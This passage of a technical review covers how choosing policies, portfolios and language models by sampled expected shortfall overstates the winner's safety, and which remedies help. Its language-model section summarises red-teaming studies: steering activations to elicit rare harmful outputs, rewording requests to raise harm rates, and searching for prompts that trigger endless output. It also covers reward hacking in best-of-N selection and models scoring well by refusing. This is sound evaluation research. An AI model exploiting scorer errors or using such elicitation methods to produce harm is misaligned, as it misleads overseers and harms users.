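The other way is to train a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues audited 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on such a model. The papers that justified relying on one gave four main reasons: the model was accurate and stable, the past decisions were random, the model family was flexible enough to include the true model, or the policy was chosen on one half of the data and evaluated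 on the other. Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains are possible even when all four conditions hold.

Splitting the data fails because two models can share the same error. Suppose option 1 has an average loss of 6 and plenty of data, and option 2 has an average loss of 10 but is rare in the log. Learning algorithms usually pull estimates based on few cases towards zero to avoid overfitting, so the first model might predict 5 for option 2. The policy chooses option 2, and a second model trained on the other half of the data also predicts about 5. The team reports that losses will fall by 1, but they will rise by 4.

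Bastani and colleagues tested how large such errors can be by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, based on a real programme but constructed so that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. However, after seeing the critique, one of the research groups produced new estimates without a prediction model, and these did establish real gains.

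The audit and the simulation concern average outcomes, not tails. Predicted improvements in ES are probably no more reliable, since a model has far fewer cases to learn from in the tail, but Bastani and colleagues did not test this.

A more cautious approach applies the risk measure to the learner's uncertainty about the environment. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, use the log to estimate how probable different versions of the environment are, then choose the policy with the lowest risk across those versions. With ES at α = 0.9, the score is the policy's average loss in the worst 10% of plausible environments. A policy that does well only if some poorly known detail is favourable will score badly. The method depends on the true environment belonging to the family the team assumed.

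### When every choice is right and the risk is still higher

When a company retrains a policy at hundreds of sites, some sites may draw unlucky training samples, a risk that no test of a single policy can reveal. Besbes and Rieger measure this risk by pooling the losses from all the sites, where each site draws its own training sample, picks an action, and then faces a new outcome. The ES of the pooled losses reflects bad luck in both the training samples and the outcomes.

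They compare this pooled ES with the lowest ES achievable by someone who knows the true distribution. The excess, called regret, has two parts:

regret = (average true ES of the selected actions − lowest possible ES) + (pooled ES − average true ES of the selected actions).

The first part comes from picking inferior actions, and the guarantees from Lee and colleagues and from Soma and Yoshida control it. The second is the sample-risk premium. Neither part can be negative. The pooled ES uses one cutoff for all sites, whereas the average uses the best cutoff for each action, and a shared cutoff can't do better than separate ones. Tossing a coin between policies does not help for the same reason.

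In their example, α = 0.5 and the outcome is 0 with probability 3/4 or 2 with probability 1/4. Action 0 always costs 1. Action 1 costs whatever the outcome is. The ES of action 0 is 1. The worst half of action 1's outcomes is a cost of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its ES is also 1, and both actions are optimal. A learning rule picks action 0 if the first training observation is 2, and action 1 otherwise. The pooled losses follow directly:

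- A site picks action 0 with probability 1/4 and loses 1.
- It picks action 1 with probability 3/4, then loses 2 with probability 1/4. Together that is 3/16.
- Otherwise it loses nothing, with probability 9/16.

The worst half consists of the 3/16 with a loss of 2, the 4/16 with a loss of 1, and 1/16 with no loss. The pooled ES is (6/16 + 4/16)/(1/2) = 1.25. This is 0.25 above the lowest possible, even though no site ever picked a bad action. All of the excess is premium, and it stays at 0.25 no matter how many training observations each site has, because the rule keeps switching between the two actions.

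The premium is zero if one cutoff is best for all the selected actions. Suppose half the company's warehouses run A and half run B, and the 20 test cases represent their true losses. At α = 0.9, a cutoff of 7 is best for both policies, so the pooled ES is 9.5, the average of 11 and 8. At α = 0.95, the best cutoffs lie between 10 and 12 for A and between 7 and 9 for B. These ranges don't overlap, so the pooled ES of 11 includes a premium of 0.5. If the company cares only about average loss, the premium is always zero, because the average of the sites' averages is the overall average.

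### How fast the premium shrinks

When one action is clearly best, more training data reduces the premium. Besbes and Rieger study rules that minimise sampled ES over a single number, such as the size of an order. Under their conditions, the chosen number approaches the best one at rate 1/√T. The true ES is flat near the best action, so an error raises it in proportion to the square of the error. The first part of the regret therefore shrinks as 1/T.

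If losses vary smoothly around the cutoff, a small error in the cutoff also adds regret proportional to the square of the error, so the premium shrinks as 1/T too. If many outcomes share exactly the cutoff loss, and that loss changes with the action, the added regret is proportional to the error itself. The premium then shrinks only as 1/√T, and with enough data it makes up nearly all of the regret.

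A shop that orders stock each day is an example of the slower rate. Each unit costs ½ and sells for 1, demand is uniform between 0 and 1, and α = 0.9. If demand is at least x, an order of x makes a profit of x/2, which is a loss of −x/2. The best order is 0.05, so the loss is exactly the same on 95% of days. Shops with different samples place slightly different orders, and each order has its own cutoff.

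Besbes and Rieger calculated the premium's share of regret for this shop. They also estimated it for two smooth examples with squared losses at α = 0.95, using 12,000 training samples at each size.

| Example | Smallest sample | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, exponential outcomes | 74.4% (T = 100) | 84.8% (T = 1,600) |
| Squared loss, lognormal outcomes | 93.4% (T = 100) | 93.5% (T = 1,600) |
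| Shop orders | 76.3% (T = 110) | 97.3% (T = 6,430) |

The shares are large, but the regret shrinks in every row. For the shop, where the lowest possible ES is −0.0125, the premium falls from about 0.0074 at T = 110 to about 0.0013 at T = 6,430. The limiting theory can also be inaccurate at these sample sizes. In the lognormal example, the premium should eventually be 418 times the other part of the regret, but at T = 1,600 it is only about 14 times.

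In the smooth case, the formula for regret also favours learning rules whose chosen action varies little from sample to sample. It weights the variance of the action 1 + K times as heavily as the square of its average error, where K is the limiting ratio of the premium to the other part, such as the 418 above. A rule that picks nearly the same, slightly wrong action from every sample can therefore have a lower pooled ES than one that is right on average but varies.

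### Why the premium is not the optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is an error in an estimate, whereas the premium compares two true risks. In the two-action example, the learning rule doesn't score the actions, so it cannot overrate its choice, but the company's premium is still 0.25.

Conversely, the winner's sampled ES can be too low even when the premium is zero. When the warehouse team picked the best of 100 policies with identical standard normal losses, using 1,000 cases each, the winner's sampled ES averaged 1.87 and its true ES was 2.06. The premium is zero here because every policy has the same cutoff and it makes no difference which one each site deploys. Testing the winner on fresh cases would correct the estimate of 1.87. In the two-action example, testing on fresh cases would only confirm that each site's action has an ES of 1, and the pooled ES would still be 1.25.

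The premium matters to a company or regulator responsible for many separately trained systems, whereas a team that has already chosen one policy for one warehouse faces only that policy's own ES. Besbes and Rieger prove their rates for actions described by a single number, so the rates don't show how large the premium is for neural networks, whose behaviour can differ between training runs in many ways at once.

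## What happens when language models or their answers are ranked by tail risk?

A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. A team can use tail risk to rank models, prompts or settings for one model, or candidate answers to one prompt. When the team ranks models or settings, each sampled case is usually a prompt and one recorded response. When it ranks answers, the prompt stays the same and the cases are the scores that different judges or users give each answer.

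### Prompts and responses have separate tails

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, distinguish between risk from the prompt, risk from the sampled response, and risk from differences between groups of people. This matters because ES can rank two models in opposite orders depending on which tail the team uses.

Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, and a response has a loss of 100 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Model P always fails on one prompt and never on the others. Model R fails on 1% of its responses to every prompt. At α = 0.95:

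| How the team computes ES | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Over all prompts and responses together | 20 | 20 |
| Over prompts, using the average loss on each | 20 | 1 |
| Over the responses to each prompt, then averaged across prompts | 1 | 20 |

An evaluation that records one response per prompt estimates the value in the top row, so it cannot tell these two models apart.

### Eleven models and 901 prompts

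In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) ranked eleven models by ES at α = 0.95. They gave every model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and recorded one response to each. Three language models acted as judges and scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. A category with a combined score of h adds −ln(1 − h) to the loss. At α = 0.95, the tail holds about 45 of the 901 prompts.

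| Model | Mean loss | ES | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
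| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

Ranking by the mean gives the same order except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap second and third place. The two rankings are similar partly because the tail makes up much of the mean. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean loss (0.05 × 1.69 = 0.084 out of 0.158) and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

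Abhishek and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. Wherever one model's ES is more than twice another's, its mean risk is at least 2.9 times as high. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both mean risk and ES, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as a case where tail risk changes the decision.

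To find out which differences are real, the paper resamples the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model, and computes an interval for the difference in ES between each pair. The interval excludes zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. For six close pairs listed in the paper, the intervals extend about 0.6 to 1.9 on either side of their midpoints, which is 13% to 23% of those models' ES. A tail of 45 prompts can therefore separate two models only if their ES differs by roughly that much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B differ by 0.028, and separating them would take about 670,000 prompts, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

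The one swap between the rankings is also doubtful. Judging by the models' separate intervals, an interval for the 0.28 difference in ES between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would exclude zero only if their ES estimates had a correlation above about 0.8. The loss formula adds to the noise because a category score of 0.95 contributes 3.0 to the loss, while a score of exactly 1 contributes 13.8, the maximum. If one prompt in the tail moved between these two scores, ES would change by 0.24.

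A team that wants only the safest of the eleven models is unlikely to be misled by chance, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by about seven standard errors. Choosing among the next four is much closer to picking at random.

The choice of judges matters more here than the choice between the mean and ES. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the ranked models. Leaving out either one changes the order of three pairs of models, and adding more prompts would not remove this dependence on the judges. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a model can earn a low harm score by refusing to answer.

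### Prompts and settings

After choosing a model, a team still has to choose its instructions and settings, and software can generate candidates far faster than people can test them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems in which a model rewrites its own instruction. The model proposed four rewrites in each of 20 rounds, and the system scored all 80 on the same small set of test items. The chosen instruction's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate items by about as much as random noise would produce.

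Those systems chose by accuracy. A tail score would leave them with much less data, since some of the test sets had only 16 items, and at α = 0.95 the tail is the worst 5%, which is less than one item.

Worst-group scores are closer to ES. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) looks at prompts that an optimiser chose by their accuracy on the worst-served group in a multilingual toxicity task. In each of 12 runs, the researchers compared the chosen prompt with the run's other candidates on 1,000 test examples. The best candidate appeared to be 0.021 better than the chosen prompt on average, but they point out that this figure is biased upwards because it takes the best of 5 to 17 noisy estimates in each run.

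Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, chose among 24 configurations, each with its own checkpoint, system prompt and decoding rule. They ranked the configurations by 10th-percentile score, which is VaR at α = 0.9 with the sign reversed. They used 4,000 prompts to propose a lower bound on this score for each configuration and 2,500 fresh prompts to test the bounds, then picked the configuration with the highest bound that passed. Over 500 trials, the bound for the chosen configuration held 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. Their results show that a tail guarantee can still hold after selection, at least for VaR.

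### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Testing a model with one response per prompt reveals little about responses that it gives once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. The models' ranking also changed. Llama 3.1 8B had looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B, but no longer did after 1,000 responses per request.

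Here the loss is pass or fail, so if the probability of harm is p, ES is p/(1 − α), capped at 1. Ranking by ES is then the same as ranking by p, except that at α = 0.95 every model with p above 5% gets the same score.

Estimating a small p by direct sampling takes many samples, because 500 responses have only a 5% chance of including even one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a substitute distribution in which the event is common, and weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the substitute. Suppose the substitute gives harmful responses 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times as likely under the substitute as under the original. Then about 100 of 500 responses are harmful, each has a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate of p is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

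Angell and colleagues make the substitute by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards unsafe responses, which requires access to the model's weights. They report that the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. However, when the probability is 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain only one harmful response on average, and they excluded requests for which direct sampling found none. The comparison is therefore a much stronger check for more common failures.

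Picking the model with the lowest estimate introduces a new error, because it favours models whose substitutes fail to reproduce their worst behaviour. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its substitute produces the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 responses. About 99.5% of the time, 500 samples from the substitute contain none of the second kind. The estimate is then about half the true risk, and the standard error does not reflect the missing half, as when any sample misses a rare disaster. In the other 0.5% of cases, a response of the second kind appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate above 2%. These rare high estimates keep the method unbiased on average.

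The wording of the request is another source of error. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of harm from less than one in a million to 19%. They could still use 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every rewrite in the 70% had another version of the same request in the 30%, and the test therefore shows less about unfamiliar requests.

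### Searching for severe prompts in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep one response per prompt and search for the prompts that produce the worst behaviour. They studied ten models with downloadable weights, and two behaviours that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and near-total repetition. Their method, RareTrap, works in stages:

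1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure how severe the behaviour is in each response.
2. Keep the worst 10%. Make small random changes to these prompts, and accept a changed prompt only if the response is at least as severe as the mildest one kept.
3. Repeat until the target severity falls within the worst 10% of the current set.
4. Multiply the shares together.

For repetition in Qwen3 14B, three rounds of keeping the worst 10% of responses produced a set in which 41% reached the target. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and direct sampling would have found only one or two cases in that many. In four settings where direct sampling was practical, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

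The random prompts are built from a second language model's vocabulary, and changing that model changes the tail. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with Qwen3 0.6B's. When all ten models were given prompts built from Qwen3 0.6B's vocabulary, the probabilities ranged from about 0.1% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues also tested two models on two shared sets of prompts. For each of the two behaviours, the models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the riskier model's probability of repetition was 1.2 times the other model's on one set and seven times on the other set.

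The method also estimated the probability of an overlong response for two commercial models, at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. If those prompts had produced overlong responses at the same rate as the others, Claude's figure would be about 0.12%, still only about a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

Selecting a system by such an estimate can go wrong in two ways. The prompts are unlike those of real users, so the winner may be safest only on strange input, and more samples will not reveal this. The staged search also relies on moderately bad responses to find very bad ones. It can therefore underestimate the risk of a model that fails abruptly, without milder failures on similar prompts, and that model may be selected as a result. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge a further bias from tied severity values,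 which their implementation does not correct.

### Fine-tuning on the tail of each prompt's responses

A developer can also train a model to have a lower ES, as with the policies that learn from their worst runs. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute the ES of the responses to each prompt and average it across prompts, as in the bottom row of the table for models P and R. They train one model that takes the confidence level as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be. Earlier methods trained a separate model for each level.

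They tested it on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, continuing text without toxicity, and avoiding harmful responses. The main results come from a very small model, Pythia 70M, with five random seeds. They trained at five levels from α = 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The harm scores below are averages over the worst 20% of responses (α = 0.8), and higher scores are safer.

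| Model | Score on worst 20% |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 |
| Trained at α = 0.1, close to the average | 5.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 8.48 |
| Trained at α = 0.8 itself | 8.58 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 |

Training on the tail clearly improved tail performance here, and making the level adjustable barely reduced it. The differences between the last three rows are smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, about 0.2.

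A learned model supplied all these scores, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising against such a model can produce superficial improvements. They also used a different language model to rate the responses for safety, with broadly similar results. That check compared how often each model won but did not measure how bad its worst responses were, and no human evaluated the results.

### Best-of-N and the errors of the scorer

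In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one prompt, a scorer rates each, and the user receives the highest-rated answer (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). The scorer may rate the same answer differently on different occasions, and averaging several ratings reduces this error. It may also consistently overrate some answers, for example because they are long or confident, and averaging does not correct this.

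Suppose 90% of answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and 10% are bad, with a true quality of 0. Each answer's rating is its quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. The highest-rated of ten randomly chosen answers is good about 81% of the time, but the highest-rated of 100 is good only about 29% of the time, because the highest ratings go mostly to bad answers whose quality was greatly overestimated.

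Averaging 100 ratings per answer makes random errors ten times smaller, and the top-rated of 100 answers is then almost always good. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors, so if the errors are of that kind, the figure stays at 29% however many ratings the team collects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, when errors are normally distributed, the true quality of the winner approaches the quality level at which the scorer's errors are most spread out as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N with a large N is worse than picking at random.

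The problem does not show up in the ratings. The highest-rated of N answers outscores a fresh answer with probability N/(N + 1), since each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the top rating. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts this probability, which rises steadily with N, with the shortfall in true quality, which can grow in proportion to the scorer's typical error times √N.

Shihab and colleagues make the same separation when choosing between configurations. They bound the harm from a wrong choice by the sum of two terms. The first comes from sampling and shrinks as they add prompts. The second is twice the largest gap between the tail of the judged scores and the tail of real outcomes, and adding prompts does not change it.

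Scoring answers by the tail of several ratings helps with disagreement between people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, treat each answer as having a distribution of satisfaction across users and prefer answers that few users dislike. They use a smoother measure than ES, and they also derive a cautious estimate of average satisfaction that subtracts a penalty of roughly

standard deviation × √(ln(N/δ)/T),

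where T is the number of ratings per answer and δ the permitted chance of error. As on a menu of policies, the number of options matters much less than the amount of data on each. With only five ratings, sampled ES at α = 0.95 would simply be the worst rating.

Nobody has many human ratings of each answer, so Zou and colleagues substitute a learned scorer's ratings under small perturbations. They do not claim that their guarantees carry over fully to these substitutes. If the scorer overrates an answer under every perturbation, the answer gets a high average and a mild tail, and it can dominate a better answer in every rating. Using several different scorers helps only where their mistakes differ. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of scorer errors but do not eliminate it.

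Relying less on the top rating also has a modest effect. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots chose among 75 candidate actions. With one type of scorer error, always taking the top-rated action led to safety violations in 9.8% of runs, compared with 8.2% when the action was drawn at random, with higher-rated ones more likely. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the difference is only about one standard error if the runs are independent.

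### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured the optimism gap of a language model, prompt or answer chosen by sampled ES. Abhishek and colleagues rank models by ES but do not test the ranking on new prompts. Liu and colleagues include a baseline that picks whichever of five models has the best ES at test time, but the score they report is the same one used to pick the model. Shihab and colleagues use fresh prompts and hundreds of repeated trials, but with VaR rather than ES.

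A direct test would need few new ideas:

1. Fix a menu of, say, 24 configurations, and record several responses from each to a pool of perhaps 50,000 prompts.
2. Draw 900 prompts at random, pick the configuration with the lowest sampled ES at α = 0.95, and compute its ES on the rest of the pool. The difference is the part of the error that comes from luck.
3. Have people, or judges with different weaknesses, score the winner's worst responses. Any further increase in ES is the part that comes from the scorer.
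4. Repeat this many times with different numbers of prompts and configurations, and do the same for selection by the mean.

The intervals that Abhishek and colleagues report suggest the likely result of step 2. With 901 prompts, the standard error of a model's ES was between 3% and 10% of the ES itself. If 24 equally good configurations had independent errors of that size, the winner's measured ES would be about 6% to 20% too low. Testing on shared prompts would reduce this error. The size of the scorer's part in step 3 is much harder to guess, because repeated sampling with the same judges gives no information about it.

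## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Choosing by sampled ES can go wrong in three ways: the estimated risk may have no minimum, the winner's estimated risk may be too low, and the winner may be worse than another option. Few remedies deal with all three. Limits and penalties on weights can stop the estimated risk from falling without bound, and fresh data corrects the winner's estimate. A correction can improve the choice from a menu only if it treats noisy options differently from well-tested ones.

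### Limits on weights

A ban on negative weights guarantees a minimum, because every weight must then lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, asset 1 lost 3 in both cases and asset 2 lost 1 and then 2. With weight w on asset 1, the maximal loss is 2 + w for every w up to 1, so an unrestricted investor keeps lowering w. Under the ban, the investor stops at w = 0 and puts everything in asset 2, while a rule that allowed weights down to −10 would lead the investor to stop at −10. The limit determines the answer under either rule, and a new sample in which asset 1 did better would move the weights to the opposite limit.

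Ciliberti and colleagues expected the same in large portfolios, where many weights would be stuck at the limits and the weights would still vary widely between samples. Papp, Kondor and Caccioli (2021), in *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an ℓ1 constraint*, calculated the effect for independent options with normal losses. When negative weights are banned, the share of options with zero weight grows with N/T and reaches one half at twice the old critical ratio. If the options are equally good, different ones get zero weight in each sample. The ban removes more volatile options more often. For example, when an option with a standard deviation of 1 has a 16% chance of getting zero weight, one with a standard deviation of 2 has a 31% chance.

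Solving their equations at α = 0.975 shows how much data the ban saves for a given error in true ES.

| Error | Cases per option, any weights | Cases per option, no negative weights | Share of zero weights under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 34 | 2% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 13% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 34% |

The ban helps most when data are scarce. It helps very little when there are enough data to reach the accuracy a careful investor would want. It also doesn't remove the optimism gap. With one case per option, half the weights are zero and the rest follow the positive half of a bell curve. The true ES is then √π ≈ 1.77 times the lowest possible, while the estimated ES is zero. With fewer cases, the estimate becomes negative, which Papp and colleagues regard as meaningless.

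Banning negative weights introduces a bias that no amount of data removes. Suppose two options have the same expected loss, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a correlation of 0.8. The lowest-risk mixture has weights of 4/3 and −1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Under the ban, the investor can do no better than hold the first option alone, which has a standard deviation 12% higher.

### Which penalties stop the runaway

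A softer approach is to add a penalty to the sampled ES:

η × (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + … + |w_N|^p),

where η sets the strength. Caccioli, Kondor and colleagues (2014), in *Lp Regularized Portfolio Optimization*, showed that the exponent p determines whether this works, for every coherent measure. When one mixture beats another in every sampled case, shifting a units of weight between them lowers the estimated risk in proportion to a. The penalty grows roughly as a^p.

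- If p > 1, the penalty eventually outgrows the gain, so a minimum exists for any positive η.
- If p < 1, the gain outgrows the penalty, and no finite η is strong enough.
- If p = 1, both grow in proportion to a, and the result depends on the sample.

For p = 1, they worked out the case of two options, two sampled outcomes and standard normal losses. The probability that maximal loss still has no minimum is 2 × P(Z > η√2)², where Z is a standard normal variable. This is 50% without a penalty, 11% at η = 0.5 and 1.2% at η = 1, and it stays above zero for any finite η. In large problems, a penalty with p = 1 therefore raises the critical ratio but doesn't remove it. Only an infinite η does that, and it amounts to a ban on negative weights, because the weights sum to one and any negative weight would make their absolute values sum to more than one.

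A squared penalty (p = 2) always gives an answer, but the answer can depend heavily on η. For the two assets above, the investor minimises 2 + w + η(w² + (1 − w)²), and the solution is w = ½ − 1/(4η). At η = 0.01 the weight on asset 1 is −24.5, at η = 0.1 it is −2, and at η = 0.5 it is 0. As η grows further, the weight approaches ½.

*Regularizing Portfolio Optimization* (2009) proposed penalised ES as a guard against overfitting and pointed out that the problem is almost identical to support vector regression, a standard method in machine learning. Papp, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with ℓ2 regularization*, measured the effect of the squared penalty at α = 0.975. It can cut the number of cases needed for a given error by a factor of about four, so an investor with 100 options would need about 1,800 cases for a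 5% error instead of 7,200. They remark that this would be a very satisfactory gain if the starting requirement were not so large. Collecting 1,800 weekly returns still takes 35 years.

Even the factor of four probably overstates the method's benefit. The options in the test are equally good, so equal weights are best, and a squared penalty pulls the weights towards equality. An infinitely strong penalty would have no error in this test. When options differ, the same pull does harm. If two independent options have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and equal weights carry 25% more risk. A penalty with p = 1 instead tends to drop some options altogether, which reduces diversification.

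### Penalising noisy scores

Large weights matter because they make the estimate unreliable, so another approach is to limit the unreliability itself. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, minimise sampled ES over mixtures that satisfy

s² / ((1 − α)²T) ≤ U,

where s² is the sample variance of the excesses over the cutoff and U is a limit that the investor chooses. The left side is the square of the standard error of sampled ES, estimated from the data. A companion limit applies to the estimated mean return, whose variance is the portfolio's sampled variance divided by T. This companion limit also stops the runaway if there are more cases than options, because every large shift of weight then raises the sampled variance.

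Tests of the method used simulated returns for ten stocks. With 250 days of normally distributed returns and α = 0.95, the portfolios chosen by plain ES minimisation varied widely. For an expected return of 0.1% a day, their true ES ranged from 1.3% to 4%. Penalised portfolios varied less and came closer to the best achievable combinations of risk and return. But minimising the sampled variance did better still, both for normally distributed returns and for a heavier-tailed symmetric distribution. In a third market, all ten stocks crashed together on 5% of days. There the penalised portfolios did best on average, and minimising variance was no better than minimising plain ES.

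Ban, El Karoui and Lim (2016), in *Machine Learning and Portfolio Optimization*, used real returns on groups of US industry portfolios from 1994 to 2013. They chose weights from the previous 120 months, recorded the next month's return, and repeated this for ten years. They set the limits by cross-validation, which divides the past data into parts and tests each candidate limit on a part not used to fit the weights.

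With five and ten portfolios, the method significantly improved the Sharpe ratio over plain optimisation, at the 5% and 10% levels respectively, and also beat norm penalties and equal weights. With 49 portfolios, no strategy differed significantly from plain optimisation. The method was needed most in this case, because 120 months of data gave only 2.4 cases per option, but it showed no clear benefit. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of standard deviation, so these results provide little evidence about tail risk.

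The limits bias the choice for as long as they exclude the mixture with the lowest true ES. El Karoui and colleagues accept this bias because they care about performance on limited data, which it improved in their simulations. Ban and colleagues prove that the choice approaches the true optimum if the penalty fades as cases accumulate.

A more serious weakness is that the standard error comes from the same sample. For the disaster-prone policies, the standard error is about 40 if the 500 cases include a single disaster, but only 0.11 if they include none. A limit on the standard error would therefore exclude the policies whose samples include a disaster and keep equally dangerous ones whose samples don't.

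### Fresh cases for the winner

A team can correct a winner's score by running the winner on new cases that played no part in the choice. For the best of 100 equally good policies with 1,000 cases each, 1,000 new cases would raise the average score from 1.87 to almost exactly the true ES of 2.06. If the team can generate cases, this adds only 1,000 runs to the original 100,000, because only the winner needs to be run again.

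When the amount of data is fixed, holding back cases to score the mixture fairly leaves fewer for choosing its weights, which makes the mixture worse. An investor with 100 options and 1,200 cases at α = 0.975 can expect an error of about 25% if all the cases are used to choose the weights. Holding back half leaves six cases per option, and the expected error rises to about 39%.

A fresh score becomes biased once the team uses it to choose a policy. Suppose the team tests policies one after another until one gets a fresh score below 1.95. If each policy has a true ES of 2.06 and is run on 1,000 fresh cases, it has about a 7% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is nearly 80%. The team would need another set of cases to estimate the passing policy's ES without this selection bias.

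Fresh cases can also miss the same rare disaster that the old ones missed. The audit of inflated policy gains found that holding back data fails when a prediction model has to fill in the missing outcomes.

Statisticians have developed ways to correct the winner's score without setting data aside. Bastani and colleagues object that these methods improve only the evaluation, since a more accurate score for an ineffective policy does not produce a better policy.

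### A menu of three policies

To improve the choice itself, a team has to account for how noisy each score is. Suppose it has tested policy D on few cases, E on many and F on very many.

| Policy | Sampled ES | Standard error | Upper bound | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8.0 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| E | 9.0 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| F | 10.5 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 10.5 |

D has the lowest sampled ES, but E has the lowest upper bound. Each upper bound is the sampled ES plus 2.13 standard errors. If the errors are normal, each bound has a 1/60 probability of being too low, so the probability that all three hold is at least 95%.

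Choosing by the lowest bound limits the harm from a wrong choice. Suppose every true ES lies within 2.13 standard errors of its estimate. Then:

1. The true ES of the chosen policy is at most its upper bound.
2. That bound is at most the upper bound of the policy that is truly best, because the chosen policy has the lowest bound.
3. The upper bound of the best policy is at most its true ES plus 2 × 2.13 of its standard errors.

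The limit on the harm therefore depends only on how accurately the team has measured the best policy. If the team instead picks the policy with the lowest estimate, the limit also includes that policy's standard error, which is often among the largest.

If the team has no reason to expect the three policies to be similar, D is safer than E with a probability of about 65%. By picking E, the team avoids the chance that D is much worse than it looks, but accepts an expected ES that is higher by 1.

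The last column shows shrinkage, the cure that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. It pulls each score towards a common value m:

shrunk estimate = m + (score − m) × τ²/(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the score's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of true ES across policies. The table uses m = 10 and τ = 1. D's score moves most of the way to 10 because it is so noisy, and E comes out lowest.

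Shrinkage removes the optimism gap on average if m and τ are right and the errors are roughly normal. It changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, as they are on this menu.

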